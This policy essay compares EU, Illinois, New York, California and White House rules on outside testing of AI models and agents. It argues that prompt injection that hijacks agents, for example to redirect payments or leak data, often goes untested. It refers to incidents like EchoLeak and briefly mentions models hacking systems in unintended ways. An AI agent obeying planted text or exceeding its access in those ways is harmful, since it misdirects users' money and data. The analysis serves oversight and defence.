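A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has been through the full process, or one on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

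The exception makes sense for dangerous abilities, since a model that knows less chemistry is unlikely to give more help with a weapon. It works badly for hijacking, because even models with nearly equal exam scores differed widely in robustness in the 2026 competition. A developer that hasn't tested its new model for injection may not know of any difference in robustness, so the exception could reward companies for not testing.

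The other exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer has to start the search early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. It must then take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much difference that should make. Only a few organisations do this work for all the large developers, so failed searches may be common.

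Even when a model gets an outside evaluation, the Code may not require it to cover ordinary prompt injection. The Code names four systemic risks: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, manipulation of large populations, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Planted text that made agents attack a power grid would clearly qualify, but text that redirected one company's invoice payment would not. A flaw like EchoLeak, which could expose every customer of a widely used product, is a less clear case. Developers must also look for other risks to public security and society, but they could argue that a data leak isn't serious enough to count.

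The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an interface or to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, so these powers don't create a programme of routine tests.

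### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 as *Public Act 104-0538*. It covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. These details come from the engrossed bill, the version before final passage.

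The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. The section doesn't mention access to the model for testing.

That fits the audit's purpose. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, which supports the law, calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not what the model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough.

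A developer could voluntarily bring prompt injection into the audit. Its framework could promise, for example, that outsiders would attack every agent before release and that the company wouldn't release an agent that let them steal money. The auditor would then have to check whether the company had kept that promise, and the state could enforce it. But companies know this when they write their frameworks, which gives them a reason to make vague promises that are easier to keep.

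They also have no duty to mention ordinary prompt injection. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed causes, but if each redirected payment were worth $20,000, a single incident would have to include more than 50,000 of them to exceed the damage threshold.

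New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and sources disagree about whether it requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York required a single audit when a developer became large enough for the law to apply. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds no audit requirement in New York or California. The law firm is probably right, because its comparison takes account of New York's later amendments and a second firm's analysis supports it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit Illinois's most significant departure from the other two states' laws. The news report may describe an earlier version of the New York act.

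### California's market for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who assess AI. Neither law makes anyone hire them.

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors who have shown that they can assess the risks of an AI model or system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law does not require any company to use one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary.

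Earlier versions of the law went much further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a bill that would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. By mid-2026, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill instead proposed a state commission to publish a minimum standard and a more demanding one. The enacted law contains neither the immunity nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

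From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", a check of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition seems to exclude ordinary red-teaming. A researcher who tests whether a shopping agent can be hijacked isn't auditing legally required controls, so they shouldn't need to register.

The most useful part of AB 1405 for agent testing is its requirement that the auditor's report disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who tested an agent but saw only its final replies would have to disclose that. The law gives auditors no right to better access, but readers of a clean result could at least find out how little the auditor saw.

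### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) confirms that it is not legally enforceable.

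The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The outside party assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

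Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company could satisfy it with an evaluator who attacks an agent to see whether the monitor raises an alarm, or with one who reads the monitor's logs and interviews the staff who run it. The companies will meet to agree on standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

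The accord includes a promise that models won't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This seems to be a response to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The published wording doesn't mention outsiders who hijack an agent. The chief executive of Microsoft, whose Copilot had the EchoLeak flaw, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

### Who chooses the tester, and what a bad result can do

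| | Outside check | Who chooses the outsider | Who sees the result | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Model evaluation, with two exceptions | The developer | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, if the developer or the Commission finds the risk unacceptable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions | No |
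| New York RAISE Act | None required | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None required | The client | The client | No |
| White House accord | Assessment of controls, unenforceable | The company | A committee of the company's board | Only if the company decides to stop it |

In every regime where an outsider takes part, the company under review picks that outsider. The rules meant to limit the resulting pressure differ. Illinois bans an audit if the auditor or the company has a financial interest in the other, and bans payment that depends on the findings. The EU Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's AB 1405 goes furthest because it also bans any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A consulting company that runs a joint business with a developer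 might therefore qualify under the EU Code but not under AB 1405.

Independence rules also have to deal with the cost of testing. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a copy of a news report, says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Related models might share blind spots, though this one may have been the best tool available. The EU Code requires developers to give evaluators an adequate computing budget. The other texts don't address who supplies the attacking model or what it should be able to do.

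Illinois has the strongest publication requirement. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it. Under the engrossed text, even the copy that state officials request may have redactions.

The EU Code has stronger rules on release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer must submit a report on the model, including external evaluations, before release, and must take corrective action if it finds the risks unacceptable. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so an outside tester's finding stops a release only if it breaches those criteria or the Commission intervenes.

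Illinois's audit comes too late to have that effect. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, several models could appear between one audit and the next. Auditors can establish afterwards that a company broke its own release rule. Latham & Watkins report that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million. That isn't much for a company that earns billions, so the embarrassment of a published finding may matter more.

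### Agents that deployers assemble

All these rules on outside checks, except California's, apply to the company that trains the model. The Illinois audit doesn't cover a business that connects a model to its own mailbox and payment system, because that business hasn't trained anything. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. The EU Code requires developers to test with realistic tools, but only to the extent that they know how their customers will connect the model. OpenAI, for example, can't know that a particular wholesaler lets its agent approve payments up to $50,000.

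The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, and these duties can fall on whoever builds the agent. The Act calls a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name a "provider", and an organisation that uses one a "deployer". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output by exploiting their vulnerabilities, which fairly describes prompt injection.

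These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Even then, two gaps will remain. Answering email and paying suppliers aren't normally on the list of sensitive uses, however much money the agent controls. And for most listed uses, the company may assess its own compliance without an outside body. For example, a recruiting agent that reads applicants' CVs is an obvious target for text planted in them. Its maker will have to make it resistant to such attacks, but usually won't have to let a third party test whether it is.

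California's SB 813 offers deployers a small incentive to go further, because its rule about lawsuits covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its development. A wholesaler whose agent leaked customers' bank details could point to an audit as evidence that it had taken care. This would encourage good testing only if courts asked what the audit involved. A review of the wholesaler's written policies shouldn't count for as much as a serious attempt to hijack the agent.

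Extending a yearly audit to every company with an agent would be excessive, since many agents can do little damage. A narrower rule could require an outside adversarial test only when an agent reads content from strangers and can also move money or send confidential data without a person's approval. A company could avoid the test by adding an approval step, which would often be better than testing.

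### Standards for testing agents

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones are available, but few exist for attacks on agents.

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first. Testers can use the list to check that they haven't missed a type of attack, but it doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how capable the attacker should be, or what success rate is acceptable.

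Besides its request for information in January 2026, NIST has proposed "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay specifies which protections an organisation should put in place. An auditor can check for those protections, but this doesn't show whether they work against someone trying to get past them.

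CAISI's exercise with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest thing to a test method from an official body. Nobody currently has to follow its main practices, but a standard could adopt them: new attacks written for the target, held-back tasks, repeated attempts and separate results for each goal.

Without such a standard, two registered auditors could examine the same agent and reach opposite conclusions. One might use an attack generator trained against the agent and make 15 attempts per scenario, while the other might run last year's published attacks once each. The second audit would cost much less, and a company that chooses its own auditor has an incentive to prefer it.

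The White House accord lets the companies write the standard. Under California's SB 813, the state agency decides after consulting working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. California's arrangement seems better because the agency can draw on the companies' knowledge, which it needs, and still make the final decision.

### Badly designed assessments

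Six days after California's laws were signed, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that outside assessment can do harm if lawmakers design it badly. It fears that assessors could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

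The warning applies to agent security. A law can require audits of "frontier AI" without requiring anyone to test the mailbox where the attack arrives. The danger of protecting companies is also real, since the 2025 version of SB 813 would have given immunity to companies with a certificate. If the certifier had tested for weapons knowledge, a customer robbed through a hijacked agent might have lost the right to sue over a weakness that nobody had examined.

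Supporters of mandatory audits have mostly been answering a different objection, that the auditing profession isn't ready. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that Illinois has allowed until 2028 for preparation, and that the requirement will itself create auditors and methods. It adds that it is already feasible to check whether a company follows its own framework, even though experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. Capitol News Illinois reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compares it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel.

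These replies show persuasively that the audit is feasible, but it is feasible partly because it is narrow, so they don't answer the Center's worry. The NYU paper seems to acknowledge this, since its first condition for the law to work is that developers publish concrete frameworks. Didech's comparison also supports a stricter rule than the one he sponsored, because car makers have to crash real cars, and a review of their crash-testing policy wouldn't be enough.

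Industry groups have opposed some of these measures. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) opposed an earlier version of the auditor registry, and Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that some technology groups called the EU Code's external risk assessments burdensome. Cost is a fair concern when an audit produces only documents, but it is a weaker objection to a test that finds a serious vulnerability, such as a way to empty the company's bank account.

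### Government testers, private auditors or both

Proposals for who should do the testing range from private auditors to a government body that approves AI systems before release. The United States has moved a little towards government review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that gives the government 30 days to review powerful models, down from 90 days in a draft that industry had resisted. That is about the same as the 20 business days in the EU Code.

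Government institutes are well suited to testing a few dozen leading models. They can handle secret material, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already hold the full set of attacks from the 2026 competition. But they couldn't test every company's invoice-processing agent. Private auditors could grow to meet that demand, but they would compete for clients who mostly want to pass the tests.

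A mixture could use each for what it does best. Private testers would examine individual deployments, and an institute would retest a random sample of the agents they had passed, using attacks that the private testers hadn't seen. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If an auditor had missed a serious weakness in a fifth of the agents it passed, and the institute could find such weaknesses reliably, then retesting 14 of them would expose at least one with probability

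$$1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 96\%.$$

One missed weakness could be bad luck, so the institute would want a larger sample before accusing an auditor of poor work. SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation that take into account conduct casting reasonable doubt on the auditor's competence. Repeated failures in such retests would be good evidence of such conduct, but the law doesn't provide for anyone to run them.
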